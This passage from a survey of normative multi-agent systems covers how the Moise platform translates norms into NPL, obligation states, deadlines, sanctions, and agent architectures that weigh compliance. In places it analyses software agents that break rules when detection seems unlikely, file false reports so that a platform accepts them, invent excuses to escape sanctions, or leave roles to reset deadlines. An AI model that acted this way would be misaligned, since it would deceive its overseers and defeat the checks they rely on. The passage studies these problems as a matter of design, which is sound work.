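The platform does not interpret Moise norms directly. It translates the whole specification into a simpler language called NPL (Normative Programming Language), which Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010) introduced in *A Normative Organisation Programming Language for Organisation Management Infrastructures*. An NPL program contains facts, rules for inferring further facts, and norms of the form "condition -> consequence". With its variable names written out and one technical condition removed, the translation of n3 is:

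```
norm n3:
    responsible(Group, Scheme) &
    fplay(Agent, writer, Group) &
    mplayers(mBib, Scheme, Number) & Number < 1 &
    not mission_accomplished(Scheme, mBib)
 -> obligation(Agent, n3, committed(Agent, mBib, Scheme), now + 1 day)
```

The condition holds for an agent if its group is responsible for the scheme, the agent plays the role of writer or one of its sub-roles, no agent has committed to mBib, and the mission is not yet accomplished. The obligation then lists who has it, why, what the agent has to bring about, and the deadline.

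The translation requires that the mission have a free place and that it be unfinished, two conditions that do not appear in the Moise norm. In a companion paper, *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations* (2010), Hübner, Boissier and Bordini explain that the second condition lets an agent commit to a mission, achieve its goals and leave. Without it, the agent would have to stay in the scheme for as long as the scheme existed.

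A single norm covers all the goal duties:

```
norm ngoal:
    committed(Agent, Mission, Scheme) &
    mission_goal(Mission, Goal) &
    well_formed(Scheme) &
    enabled(Scheme, Goal) &
    not satisfied(Scheme, Goal)
 -> obligation(Agent, ngoal, achieved(Scheme, Goal, Agent), now + Time)
```

Here `Time` is the time allowed for the goal, and a scheme is well formed when each unfinished mission has an acceptable number of agents. Since `achieved` includes the agent, Jomi cannot fulfil Olivier's duty by writing all the sections himself. AORTA's obligations concern only the resulting state. *Normative Programming* (Hübner, 2015) allows both kinds of obligation. An "achievement" goal only has to be achieved, while a "performance" goal requires the obliged agent to do the work.

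Permissions need no translation, because NPL permits everything that no norm rules out. For n1, the platform only records that editors may take mMan. A separate norm rejects any commitment to a mission that the agent's roles neither permit nor oblige it to take.

The main advantage of translation is that designers can change the platform's behaviour without rewriting its code. For example, if agents should pursue their goals even when some missions lack agents, Hübner and colleagues need only remove `well_formed(Scheme)` from the goal norm. By 2015, according to Hübner, about 80% of the platform's code was in this normative language. Agents see only the original specification, which is shorter than the NPL program and uses the concepts of roles, missions and goals.

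### Rejecting an operation or creating an obligation

In the 2010 version of NPL, a norm has one of two consequences. An `obligation` leaves agents free to act and records what one of them must do. A `fail` marks a state of the organisation as unacceptable, and the platform uses it to carry out regimentation. Hübner and colleagues give the example of a page limit for conference papers. A `fail` norm blocks an overlong paper, while an `obligation` norm lets it through and requires the chair to decide whether to accept it.

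Suppose Olivier reports that the references are finished while Jomi is still writing sections. The platform responds in four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the scheme's current state.
2. It carries out the operation and records the references as achieved.
3. It runs the NPL program on the new state. A `fail` norm applies, because the references were not yet enabled.
4. It restores the saved copy and tells Olivier that the operation has failed.

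If no `fail` norm had applied, the platform would have kept the new state and updated every agent's obligations. It must run operations one at a time, because restoring the copy could otherwise erase another agent's changes.

The platform can undo only changes to its own records. It can reject Olivier's report, but it cannot stop him from compiling the references early. It also cannot undo the passage of time, so one default in the 2013 draft is rather odd. The translation assigns the consequence `fail` to a missed goal deadline unless the designer provides a norm for it. Taken literally, if Olivier missed a deadline, the platform would reject every operation on the scheme until he reported the goal, because every new state would still contain the missed deadline. The paper-writing scheme avoids this by obliging the editor to respond to the missed deadline.

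### Active, fulfilled, unfulfilled and inactive

An obligation in NPL has one of four states:

| State | When the obligation enters it |
|---|---|
| Active | The norm's condition comes true and the deadline is still ahead |
| Fulfilled | The objective holds no later than the deadline |
| Unfulfilled (violated) | The deadline has passed and the obligation is still active |
| Inactive (lapsed) | The norm's condition stops holding while the obligation is active |

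AORTA has no counterpart to the last state.

One operation can make two of these changes possible at once. When Olivier commits to mBib, he does what n3 requires, but he also fills the only place, so n3's condition stops holding. Under Hübner and colleagues' formal rules for NPL, his obligation could become either fulfilled or inactive. Their algorithm for the interpreter, the program that applies the rules, resolves this by checking first for fulfilment, then for a missed deadline, then for a condition that no longer holds. The order matters to Olivier because another norm obliges the editor to reward whoever fulfils n3.

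The platform is also stricter about time than AORTA. An AORTA agent that learns at the same time that a bid was made and that the deadline has passed records no violation, even if the bid was late. An NPL interpreter compares the deadline with the clock, so an objective that it first finds true after the deadline is late. A report at exactly the deadline is still on time. The platform goes by when it receives the report, so an agent that finishes its work on time but reports it late is in violation.

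A violated obligation is no longer active, and the rules do not create the same obligation again unless the earlier one lapsed. If Jaime misses the deadline for the title, he has no active obligation to write it, although the whole paper depends on it. According to Moise's guide to the platform, agents perceive only the currently active obligations, so an agent that relies on these would find nothing to do. Jaime's programmer has to make sure that Jaime still finishes overdue work. AORTA handles this case better, because it keeps an overdue obligation on record until the agent achieves the objective.

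### How NPL has changed since 2013

The current documentation, moise-lang's *NPL*, describes a language that differs from the one in the draft:

| | 2013 draft | Current NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Second part of an obligation | The reason, which identifies the norm | A condition that must stay true |
| The obligation lapses when | The norm's activation condition stops holding | The condition in the second part stops holding |
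| Deadline | A time | A time or a condition, such as a room being full |
| Response to the final state | Separate norms | Separate norms, or sanction rules attached to the norm |

The change to the second part has the largest effect. In the documentation's example, Alice must bring a value down to 0 within four seconds if the value is 5 and she is the boss. Under the older rules, her obligation would lapse if the value rose to 6, because the norm's condition would no longer hold, even though the situation had become worse. In current NPL, the designer can write that the obligation lasts only while Alice is the boss, so that a change in the value doesn't cancel it.

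A designer can also make an obligation that never lapses by writing `true` in its second part, since `true` always holds. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) do this in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*.

Newer versions of NPL also have explicit permissions and prohibitions. In the 2015 version that Hübner describes, an agent violates a prohibition by bringing about the forbidden state before the deadline, and complies if the deadline passes first. Such a prohibition can express a speed limit, which AORTA's obligations cannot.

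Conditions as deadlines bring back the problem that AORTA has with milestones, since the room may never fill.

### The paper-writing timeline

The platform sets a deadline when it creates an obligation, by adding the time allowed to the current time. Goal duties cannot begin until the scheme is well formed, so let day 0 be the moment when the last of the three missions gets the agent it needs. If every agent then takes as long as it may, the work proceeds as follows:

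| Goal | Agents | Enabled | Time allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Jaime | Day 0 | 1 day | Day 1 |
| Abstract | Jaime | Day 1 | 1 day | Day 2 |
| Section titles | Jaime | Day 2 | 1 day | Day 3 |
| Sections | Jomi and Olivier | Day 3 | 7 days | Day 10 |
| References | Olivier | Day 10 | 1 hour | Day 10, plus 1 hour |
| Conclusion | Jaime | Day 10 | 1 day | Day 11 |
| Whole paper | Jaime | Day 11 | 5 seconds | Day 11, plus 5 seconds |

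The latest finish without a violation is therefore 11 days and 5 seconds after day 0. The references add nothing to the total because Olivier compiles them while Jaime writes the conclusion. Even if he had a full day for them, the paper would be no later. For the whole paper, Jaime only has to declare that it is finished, which is why 5 seconds may be enough. (These times come from the NPL program. The table of goals in the draft allows two days for the conclusion, which would make the total 12 days and 5 seconds.)

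The writers also have up to a day after their group becomes responsible for the scheme to commit to their missions. If Jaime commits to mMan within that day, the paper can take at most 12 days and 5 seconds from when the group becomes responsible.

But Jaime does not have to commit, since n1 only permits it. If he never does, the scheme never becomes well formed and no goal duties arise. The organisation then produces no paper, yet no one has violated a duty, because the writers fulfilled their commitment duties and Jaime had none. A designer who wants to be sure of a paper should oblige the editor to take mMan.

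Each deadline is counted from when its goal becomes enabled, so an agent that finishes one goal early gets no extra time for the next. If Jaime writes the title in an hour, the abstract is due a day after that, not on day 2. One agent's delay also does not shorten the time others have, a protection that AORTA's milestone deadlines lack. If Jaime delivers the section titles on day 6, he is in violation, but Jomi and Olivier still get seven days for the sections.

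The disadvantage is that the paper as a whole has no deadline. If a conference closes submissions on day 12, a few delays can make the paper useless, and the norms contain no reference to the conference.

New writers can delay the paper even if every agent meets its obligations. The sections are finished only when all agents committed to them have reported, and a writer who joins late gets a full seven days. Suppose Jomi and Olivier are about to finish on day 10 when a third writer commits to mCol. The sections may now take until almost day 17. The mission has room for five agents, so two more could join in turn, each just before the previous one finishes. That would push the sections to almost day 31 and the paper to just before day 32. A designer could prevent this by closing the mission to newcomers once the writing starts.

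### Several writers and one place

The mission mBib has one place, but n3 applies to every writer. When the group becomes responsible for the scheme, Jomi and Olivier therefore both acquire an obligation to commit to mBib within a day. Olivier commits first, which fulfils his obligation. Jomi's obligation then lapses because the place is no longer free, so he has not violated it by not committing.

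This seems the right result, since the organisation needed only one bibliographer. In an example from Moise's guide to the platform, an agent takes advantage of this result. Carol, a writer, has one plan that commits her to writing sections and another that ignores obligations to take any other mission. Her colleague Alice takes the references, so Carol's refusal has no consequences.

If both writers were like Carol, both would be in violation after a day, although the organisation lacked only one bibliographer. The platform would not renew their obligations, because neither had lapsed. The scheme would then stall until someone volunteered, which nobody would be obliged to do.

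Jomi and Olivier may both try to commit to a mission that allows only one agent. The platform handles one request at a time, so one of them commits first. By default, the platform then rejects the other request under a `fail` norm. But the designer of the paper-writing organisation has replaced this default with a norm that accepts the extra agent and obliges the editor to respond. The mission would then have two agents, and the scheme would no longer be well formed. Since the goal norm requires a well-formed scheme, all the active goal obligations would lapse, including Jaime's obligation to write the title.

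The extra bibliographer could not solve the problem by withdrawing, because another `fail` norm prevents agents from leaving an unfinished mission. The agents could still do the work, but it would be voluntary until the references were finished and the duties returned. In this case the default is clearly better, because rejecting the second request does no harm and accepting it cancels everyone's duties.

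### Leaving a role to escape a duty

Suppose Jomi does not want to write sections and gives up the role of writer before committing to mCol. Under the 2013 rules, the platform does not allow this if it would leave the group with too few writers while the group is responsible for a scheme. The group needs only one writer and still has Olivier, so Jomi can give up the role. The condition of n2 then no longer holds for him, and his obligation to commit to mCol lapses without a violation.

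It is reasonable to let him go, since he has not yet agreed to do anything. But under the formal rules of Hübner and colleagues, the platform can create the same obligation again after it lapses, with a new deadline. Jomi could therefore leave the role after 23 hours, rejoin at once and get another day, as often as he liked. Their algorithm seems to avoid this by reactivating the old obligation, which would keep its original deadline. A designer who relies on such deadlines needs to know whether the software follows the formal rules or the algorithm.

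An agent that has committed to a mission still has to achieve the mission's goals after giving up the role, because the goal norm depends on the commitment, not on the role. Olivier would have to leave mBib to be free of the obligation to compile the references, and the default norm prevents him from leaving until he has compiled them.

It is less clear whether Olivier can give up the role while he is still committed. A `fail` norm in the scheme's program rules out commitments by agents without a suitable role. But leaving a role is an operation on the group, which has a separate program, and Hübner does not list this norm among those it triggers. The rules are clearer in other versions of the platform. S-Moise+ did not let agents give up a role before finishing its missions. Boissier and Hübner's 2009 version let agents leave roles or missions, and they proposed that other agents decide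 on sanctions for those that left work unfinished.

If a designer removes the norm against leaving missions, Hübner and colleagues expect an agent that leaves one to become obliged to commit to it again. But the formal rules do not recreate a fulfilled obligation, and Olivier has already fulfilled his obligation to commit to mBib. Jomi's obligation had only lapsed, so it returns. Olivier could therefore commit to mBib, leave at once, and pass the duty to Jomi.

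The current version of NPL lets the designer decide more directly which duties remain after an agent leaves its role. A buyer's debt can have `true` as its second part, so that it remains after the agent stops being a buyer, while an evaluator's duty to assess bids can end when the agent leaves the role.

Small changes to this part can have unexpected effects. In the 2015 version of the goal norm, Hübner makes the duty last as long as the goal is enabled, so an agent that leaves its mission would keep existing goal duties that it would lose under the 2013 rules.

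### One shared record or one in each agent

The shared record prevents the disagreements that arise in AORTA. In the bridge tender, Eve recorded Bob as late because Dave had not yet forwarded his bid. On a Moise platform, Bob would report his bid to the platform, and Dave and Eve would both see that he had fulfilled his obligation. The platform also signals whenever an obligation begins, lapses, or is fulfilled or violated, so agents do not have to tell each other.

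If an agent falsely reports a goal as achieved, however, the record is wrong and every agent works from the same error. By contrast, a false message in AORTA misleads only the agents that receive and believe it. Hübner lists monitoring among the open problems for organisation platforms, including how to obtain all the necessary data and process it in time.

AORTA agents have to decide which other agents to believe, while Moise agents have to trust whoever runs the platform. That is easy inside one company but harder in an auction where the auctioneer's own software decides who has paid on time. Jensen (2013) also objects, in *On Programming Organization-Aware Agents*, that software placed between the organisation and the agents often takes away too much of their autonomy. This applies to `fail` norms, which agents cannot break, but much less to obligations, since an agent like Carol can read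 hers on the platform and ignore it.

A central record can also fail or become overloaded. Boissier and Hübner note that S-Moise+ put all organisation management in one agent, which caused problems as systems grew. Their newer platform divides the record among shared objects, one for each group and one for each scheme. If the object for one paper stops working, agents can continue with other papers. But the agents writing that paper cannot commit to missions or report their goals, and they may be unable to show that they met their deadlines. By contrast, if Eve's AORTA component fails, only her own record is lost.

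In Moise, at least under the 2013 rules, leaving a role cancels an agent's obligations to commit to missions but not its obligations to achieve goals. Under the AORTA rules of Jensen and colleagues, leaving a role never cancels an active obligation. Moise's approach is better because it lets agents withdraw before others have started to rely on them.

A designer can use NPL without a central platform. Yan and colleagues argue that central enforcement becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems, so they put an NPL interpreter inside each agent. Each interpreter uses its own agent's beliefs, so two agents can disagree about whether a violation has occurred, as in AORTA.

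Their example is a control system for a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yoghurt or milk, though they had not yet tested it on the plant. The agent in charge of a filling station perceives how full each finished bottle is, so it has direct evidence of whether the valve worked. Separate records work well here because the agent that needs to know about a violation also observes it. In the bridge tender, Eve has to act on bids that only Dave receives, so a shared record is safer.

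## Violations, sanctions and the choice to comply

Once a record shows that an agent has violated an obligation, someone has to decide how to respond. The agent may have foreseen that response and broken the rule anyway.

Regimentation cannot cover every duty, but designers also have reasons to allow violations they could prevent. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) discuss the objection that computer programs should model ideal behaviour and never break rules. They reply that an autonomous agent may have a desire stronger than its obligation. Its obligations, such as being honest and being polite, may also conflict, and then it has to drop one.

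A rule can also be wrong in a particular case. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog whose owner orders it to cross because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. If its designer had made disobedience impossible, it would have led its owner into the road. Modgil and Luck warn in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals* that rigid enforcement can needlessly obstruct agents' goals, while leaving compliance entirely to the agents can make the whole system work worse.

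### Fixed priorities

The simplest way for an agent to decide is to follow a fixed order of priority. A BOID agent has separate sets of rules for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, which give BOID its name. It builds a set of goals by applying the rules in order of priority, skipping any rule whose result contradicts what it has already accepted.

Consider an agent that applies its beliefs first, then its intentions, obligations and desires. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, it is planning a trip to a conference:

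1. It believes that the secretary has booked an expensive flight.
2. It intends to go to the conference.
3. It is obliged to stay in a budget hotel if the flight is expensive, so it adopts this as a goal.
4. It desires a better hotel, but this contradicts the budget hotel, so it skips the desire.

If desires came before obligations, the agent would choose the better hotel and skip the obligation. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, call an agent social if its obligations override its desires, and selfish if the reverse holds. There are 24 ways to order the four sets, but the BOID papers consider only the six that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking.

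Even a social agent may violate obligations. If its intentions come before its obligations, and it has already planned to attend a conference, it will not cancel the trip to make an obligatory visit to its mother-in-law.

A fixed order is quick to apply and makes the agent predictable, but it ignores how important each obligation or desire is, so a selfish agent would skip an important duty to satisfy a trivial desire. Dastani and van der Torre note that a designer can divide the sets of obligations and desires further, so that some obligations come before some desires and others after them. The designer then has to foresee which obligations will matter most.

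In *Nu-BDI*, by Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, an agent looks for a compliant way to reach its goal before it considers a violation. In their emergency scenario, a plan requires moving people out of a dangerous area, and a norm forbids moving them to an unsafe one. If areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, the agent marks the versions of the plan that use those destinations and keeps the others. It violates norms only when it cannot otherwise achieve the goal, and then only as far as necessary.

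### Weighing the cost of a violation

An agent can also weigh what it would gain from a violation against what it would lose. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) proposed the B-DOING architecture, which treats desires, obligations and norms as separate sources of goals. In this paper, an obligation is owed to a particular agent and usually carries a penalty, while a norm is a more general rule of a group.

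One example is a software agent that buys a book. Through a series of accidents, it has committed itself to three sellers: Amazon, an eBay auction and a broker called El Cheapo. Its owner needs only one copy and can spend at most $50, so the agent has to break two of the commitments. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10.

| Seller it pays | Price | Cancellation fee | Total | Damage to public reputation |
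|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | none | $40 | Yes, at eBay |
| eBay | $35 | $10 | $45 | No |
| El Cheapo | $28 | $10 | $38 | Yes, at eBay |

The penalties alone favour Amazon, because paying it avoids the fee. The agent's norms favour eBay, because they give priority to public commitments. Its desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, even with the fee.

Dignum and colleagues propose preference orderings to settle such conflicts but offer solutions only for simple cases. If the agent could put a dollar value on the damage to its reputation, it could compare the options directly. Ignoring the minor inconvenience of disappointing El Cheapo, it should pay eBay if that value is more than $7, and El Cheapo if it is less. Amazon is never the best choice, because paying El Cheapo does the same damage at eBay and costs $2 less. The value is hard to estimate because it depends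 on things like how often the owner expects to use eBay again.

The penalty for a violation also depends on whether anyone notices it. Suppose breaking a rule gains an agent 4, the fine is 10, and the probability of detection is 0.3. The expected fine is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent expects a net gain of 1 and breaks the rule. To deter it, the organisation would have to raise the probability of detection above 0.4 or the fine above 13.33.

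Mistaken records weaken deterrence further. If an agent that complies still has a 0.1 chance of being fined, it pays 1 in fines on average. Breaking the rule then adds only 2 to its expected fines, and the probability of detection has to exceed 0.5 to deter it. Reducing mistaken fines may therefore help an organisation as much as detecting more violations.

Yan and colleagues describe earlier research by Fagundes and colleagues on self-interested agents that make this kind of calculation, using the cost of a violation and the chance of detection. An agent can do this only if it can estimate that chance and measure gains and fines on the same scale. The organisation has a harder task because it must set the fine without knowing what each agent stands to gain.

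### Deadlines and sanctions in N-2APL

Neither approach described so far accounts for time. An agent may be willing to meet two obligations but have time for only one. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) addresses this problem with N-2APL, a programming language for BDI agents that consider their goals, norms, sanctions and deadlines before choosing their plans.

An N-2APL agent receives each obligation with its deadline and the sanction for missing it. The programmer ranks the agent's goals and possible sanctions in one list, and each obligation takes the rank of its sanction. The programmer also estimates how long each plan takes. Atomic plans, such as reviewing a paper, need the agent's full attention and cannot overlap with one another. Other plans, such as taking a train, can run alongside any plan.

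The agent then builds a schedule:

1. It considers its plans in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. It drops a plan that would break a prohibition if the sanction ranks above the plan's goal.
3. If the plan is not atomic, the agent keeps it as long as there is enough time to finish by its deadline.
4. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it among the atomic plans it has already chosen, in order of deadline. It keeps the new plan only if all of them can still meet their deadlines.

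Alechina and colleagues describe a reviewer with two papers to review and a family emergency. Here is their example with illustrative times added:

| Plan | Priority | Time needed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with the emergency | Highest | 4 hours | Hour 5 |
| Review paper 2 | Middle | 3 hours | Hour 9 |
| Review paper 1 | Lowest | 3 hours | Hour 8 |

The agent schedules the emergency for hours 0 to 4, and then paper 2 for hours 4 to 7. Paper 1 has an earlier deadline than paper 2, so the agent tries to put it first. That would delay paper 2 until hour 10, which is too late, so the agent drops paper 1 and accepts the sanction. If paper 2 were due at hour 10, the agent could do everything on time. (Taken literally, the published algorithm doesn't restore paper 2's start time after rejecting paper 1. A programmer has to add this step, or the agent will start paper 2 at hour 7 and miss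 the deadline anyway.)

*A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues, implements the language and uses it in a location-based game. One agent drives a virtual truck of radioactive waste and loses 500 points if it enters a forbidden area. Its priorities, in order, are to reach position (2,2) within two minutes, to avoid losing points, and to drop part of its load. The truck will therefore enter the forbidden area if it has to in order to reach (2,2), but not in order to drop its load.

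The ranking is strictly ordinal, so one higher-ranked item outweighs any number of lower-ranked ones. The truck would cross two forbidden areas and lose all 1,000 points it starts with if that were the only way to reach (2,2). An N-2APL agent also assumes that a violation always leads to the sanction. It would make the same choice whether the chance of detection was 1% or 100%, so it cannot represent the calculation about fines above.

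Alechina and colleagues chose an ordinal ranking to keep scheduling fast. If priorities were numbers that the agent could add up, finding the best set of plans would be at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable items that fit into a bag. No known method solves every case of it quickly. The N-2APL algorithm takes time proportional to the square of the number of plans, but its schedule may not be the best one. For example, an agent with three equally important reviews might write one long review when it could have written the two short ones.

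An N-2APL agent also abandons an obligation as soon as it can no longer meet the deadline, because continuing will not prevent the sanction. This makes sense for the agent, but a conference chair would much prefer a late review to none. To get late reviews, the chair needs another obligation for reviewers who have missed the deadline.

### Duties that arise from a violation

An obligation that arises because an agent has violated another one is called a contrary-to-duty obligation. A library's rules might include one: return the book, and if you fail to, pay a fine. Standard deontic logic has trouble with such rules, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Applied to the library, his puzzle has four statements, where r means that Bob returns the book and f means that he pays a fine:

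1. Bob ought to return the book: O r.
2. It ought to be that if he returns the book, he does not pay a fine: O(r → ¬f).
3. If he does not return the book, he ought to pay a fine: ¬r → O f.
4. He does not return the book: ¬r.

In standard deontic logic, statements 1 and 2 imply that Bob ought not to pay a fine, while statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought to. These conclusions contradict each other in that logic, even though the statements seem consistent and none seems to follow from the others.

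Rewriting the third statement as O(¬r → f), to match the second, removes the contradiction but makes the statement redundant, because it then follows from the first statement alone. The first statement also implies "it ought to be that if Bob does not return the book, he burns down the library". Rewriting the second statement as r → O ¬f, to match the third, makes it follow from the fourth, because in this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

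The puzzle arises because O describes only an ideal situation, in which Bob returns the book and there is nothing to fine him for. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when the situation is already less than ideal. AORTA's conditional obligations avoid the puzzle by making the duty to pay depend on a recorded violation. If Bob returns the book on time, the duty to pay never arises, so the library does not need a rule against paying.

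Another solution is the operator ⊗ in Defeasible Deontic Logic. The formula p ⊗ q means that p is obligatory and that, if the agent violates p, q becomes obligatory as compensation. Robaldo and Liga, in *On the interplay between entailments among obligations and their violations*, apply a similar idea to a tenant, John, who must pay his rent or else leave the apartment. Their system stores the duty to leave from the start but puts it into force only when John violates the duty to pay.

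A designer still has to decide whether the duty to pay the fine replaces the duty to return the book. If the fine fully compensates for the loss of the book, Bob may keep it. Under AORTA's rules, the overdue obligation stays on record, so he would have to both pay the fine and return the book.

Contrary-to-duty obligations also complicate the original choice. Broersen and colleagues discuss the case of Al, who has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris and must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. The task may be trivial, but Al would seem unreliable if he neither did it nor told Bob. The duty to tell Bob does not exist until Al decides against the task, yet Al should consider it before deciding. An agent that only compares the two promises will overlook this duty. The full version of BOID therefore works out all the consequences of each option before choosing one.

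### The editor's duty to sanction

Moise expresses sanctions as duties of other agents. In the paper-writing organisation, the editor, Jaime, has to respond when a writer fails. Suppose that Jomi ignores his duty to commit to writing sections. According to the norms in Hübner's 2013 draft, this should happen:

1. After a day, Jomi's obligation becomes unfulfilled.
2. Norm n4 then obliges Jaime to commit to a mission called ms within three hours.
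3. The mission contains a single goal, "sanction", which belongs to a separate monitoring scheme. Once Jaime has committed, he should acquire a duty to achieve this goal.

The norms do not specify the sanction, so Jaime's programmer has to decide. Similar norms require Jaime to respond to missed goals, incompatible roles and missions that have too many agents.

As written, the example would let Jomi escape punishment. The program generated from these norms omits n4. Even if a designer added it, the monitoring scheme is well formed only when agents have taken both ms and the mission for giving rewards, unless the missing mission's goal has already been achieved. Goal duties arise only in well-formed schemes, so Jaime would have no duty to punish Jomi until someone had also committed to rewarding an agent. The program would then give him a year to do it, whereas the table of goals allows no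 time at all.

The norm about missed goals applies to any agent's goals, including those of the editor, Jaime. Another odd result is that if he is late with the title, he becomes obliged to commit to sanctioning himself.

### Who enforces the enforcer's duty?

Jaime may prefer not to punish a colleague. If he ignores the duty to commit to ms, the violation has no consequences because it triggers no other norm. If he commits but misses the deadline for the sanction, the monitoring scheme uses the platform's default and rejects further operations until he reports that he has applied the sanction. The platform accepts reports without checking them, so he could get around this with a false report.

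NPL(s), Yan and colleagues' extension of Moise's normative language, gives sanctions their own rules. A norm can name the sanction rules to check when an agent fulfils or violates it, and each rule can have a condition. In their example, Alice has three seconds to bring a value down to 0:

- If she fails and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine of 20.
- Another norm then multiplies the fine by 10 and gives Bob two seconds to collect 200 from Alice.
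- If Bob fails, a further sanction rule calls for his removal from the system.

The interpreter only records that Bob should be removed, and the example assumes that the environment will remove him. Without that assumption, another enforcer would have to remove Bob and might also fail. Removing Bob also leaves Alice's fine uncollected, since the example gives nobody else the duty to collect it.

The chain of enforcers has to end somewhere. In Dybalova and colleagues' game, the organisation's own software deducts the points, so no agent has to be willing to punish the truck. This works because the points exist only in the game's records. Collecting a fine in real money requires access to the offender's account, and many other sanctions require someone's judgement. Robaldo and Liga end the chain with a person. If John also refuses to leave the apartment, their system marks the next penalty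 as "to be decided" by a judge or another authority.

Yan and colleagues also divide enforcement into five capabilities, which they take from an earlier model of sanctioning. The table applies them to the bottling plant:

| Capability | What it does | In the bottling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Notices conduct that a norm covers | Reads how full each finished bottle is |
| Evaluator | Judges whether the conduct complied, and chooses a sanction | Chooses a new flow estimate, or cleaning after three violations in a row |
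| Executor | Applies the sanction | Adjusts the estimate or cleans the valve |
| Controller | Checks whether earlier sanctions worked | Left out |
| Legislator | Revises the norms and sanctions | Left out |

The division lets one agent judge and another punish, and it lets the evaluator consider an agent's history. But the example leaves out the two capabilities needed to check whether sanctions improve behaviour and to change the sanctions if they don't. It also assumes that executors always obey, which is reasonable for a valve with one owner but ignores the problem of the reluctant editor in an open system.

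### Can one act incur two penalties?

An evaluator also has to decide how many violations an act involves. Standard deontic logic includes the principle that if p is obligatory and p implies q, then q is obligatory. If John must pay £100 in cash, it follows that he must pay £100. If he pays nothing, he violates both obligations, and a program that attaches a penalty to each would punish him twice.

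Robaldo and Liga reject the principle for this purpose. They treat obligations as a list of tasks, each with a penalty for failing to do it, and no law sets a penalty for failing to do the more general task. In their system, an obligation to do one task therefore implies an obligation to do another only if the two tasks are equivalent. If John's landlord also accepts euros, paying £100 is equivalent to paying its value in euros, so doing either fulfils both obligations. If John pays nothing, he violates both but incurs only one penalty.

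This prevents double punishment for obligations that the logic generates, but one failure can still violate two obligations that an organisation states separately. In the bridge tender, a bidder who misses both the fixed deadline and the compliance check has violated two obligations. Because they are not equivalent, Robaldo and Liga's rule would allow two penalties. AORTA would record only one violation, because its records leave out the deadline. This seems fairer to the bidder, but it is an unintended result of the notation. A designer who wants one penalty would need to specify that in the sanction rules.

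Robaldo and Liga assume that an obligation without a penalty is ineffective. This is too strong for software agents, since a social BOID agent gives its obligations priority whether or not there is a penalty. The assumption is more reasonable for self-interested agents, and designers of an open system have to expect some of those.

### Disobedience with reasons

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that detecting violations is not enough, because the same conduct can call for different responses. If a speed camera catches a driverless taxi, the reading does not show whether the taxi was saving time, rushing a sick passenger to hospital or using an out-of-date map. The paper therefore distinguishes four types of intentional violation from unintentional ones, mainly by the reasons that the agent gives:

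| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds to arrive sooner and hopes nobody notices | Apply the sanction and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record the violation but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to get the rule changed | Apply the sanction and consider reforming the rule |
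| Trolling | A car always speeds so that its owner can show off | Apply the sanction and ignore the case when considering reforms |
| Unintentional violation | An agent did not know about the rule | Usually respond more mildly and make the rule clearer |

The institution first determines whether the agent broke a norm. If so, it checks the reason offered, classifies the case and responds. If it cannot confirm the reason, it classifies the case as direct disobedience by default. Waiving a sanction does not erase the violation, so the institution can still track how often it makes exceptions.

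Agents can also use reasons to make their own decisions. In the activists' case, an agent compares open protest with obeying the rule. The agent gives each reason two weights, one for how strongly it supports an option and one for how strongly it counts against the alternative. The reasons for protest, such as public health, total 8 in favour of protest and 5 against obeying. The reasons for obeying, such as avoiding a ban, total 4 in favour of obeying and 3 against protest. Protest is acceptable because the 8 in its favour is at least the 3 against it, and it is required because the 5 against obeying is more than the 4 in favour. One more point in favour of obeying would make protest optional. The example illustrates the method with made-up weights and doesn't show where an agent would get reliable ones.

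### Invented reasons

If a good reason cancels a sanction, agents have an incentive to invent reasons. Suppose again that a violation gains an agent 4, with a fine of 10 and a 0.3 chance of detection. If a false story about an emergency succeeds half the time, the expected fine falls from 3 to 1.5. Doubling the fine for agents whose stories fail would bring it back to 3, but would also punish honest agents who cannot prove what happened.

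The incentive to lie varies by type. Activists and trolls both receive the sanction, so a troll who pretends to be protesting gains only a chance to influence the rules. Agents gain the most by falsely claiming a justified exception or an innocent mistake.

The basic check in Slavkovik and colleagues' proposal is rather weak. It requires only that a reason be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. A taxi that claims its passenger was ill could pass just because nobody has evidence about the passenger. The institution would therefore need a stricter policy for granting waivers, which the proposal allows.

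One remedy is to make the agent prove its claim, for example with a record that it arrived at a hospital. Robaldo and Liga describe a similar practice for payments. It is hard to show that John made no payment, so the law often requires the person with the duty to keep proof of having met it. This works for emergencies that leave records, but less well for the guide dog, which may have only its own sensor data to show that a car was coming.

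It is easier to check whether an emergency happened than whether it was the agent's reason for speeding. The emergency alone may be enough for a waiver, since the passenger needed to reach the hospital whatever the taxi's motive. Claims of ignorance are harder to check because they concern what the agent knew. On a Moise platform, a log could show that the agent had received the obligation, which would rule out some false claims. A BDI agent also stores explicit beliefs and intentions that an inspector could examine, but in an open system its owner may refuse access or alter the records.

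Slavkovik and colleagues offer a conceptual design and have not tested it on agents that lie. They acknowledge that the design implicitly assumes an infallible institution, and they leave appeals to future work. Appeals matter more as the checks become stricter, because stricter checks will reject more true reasons along with the false ones.

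## What verification and training experiments show

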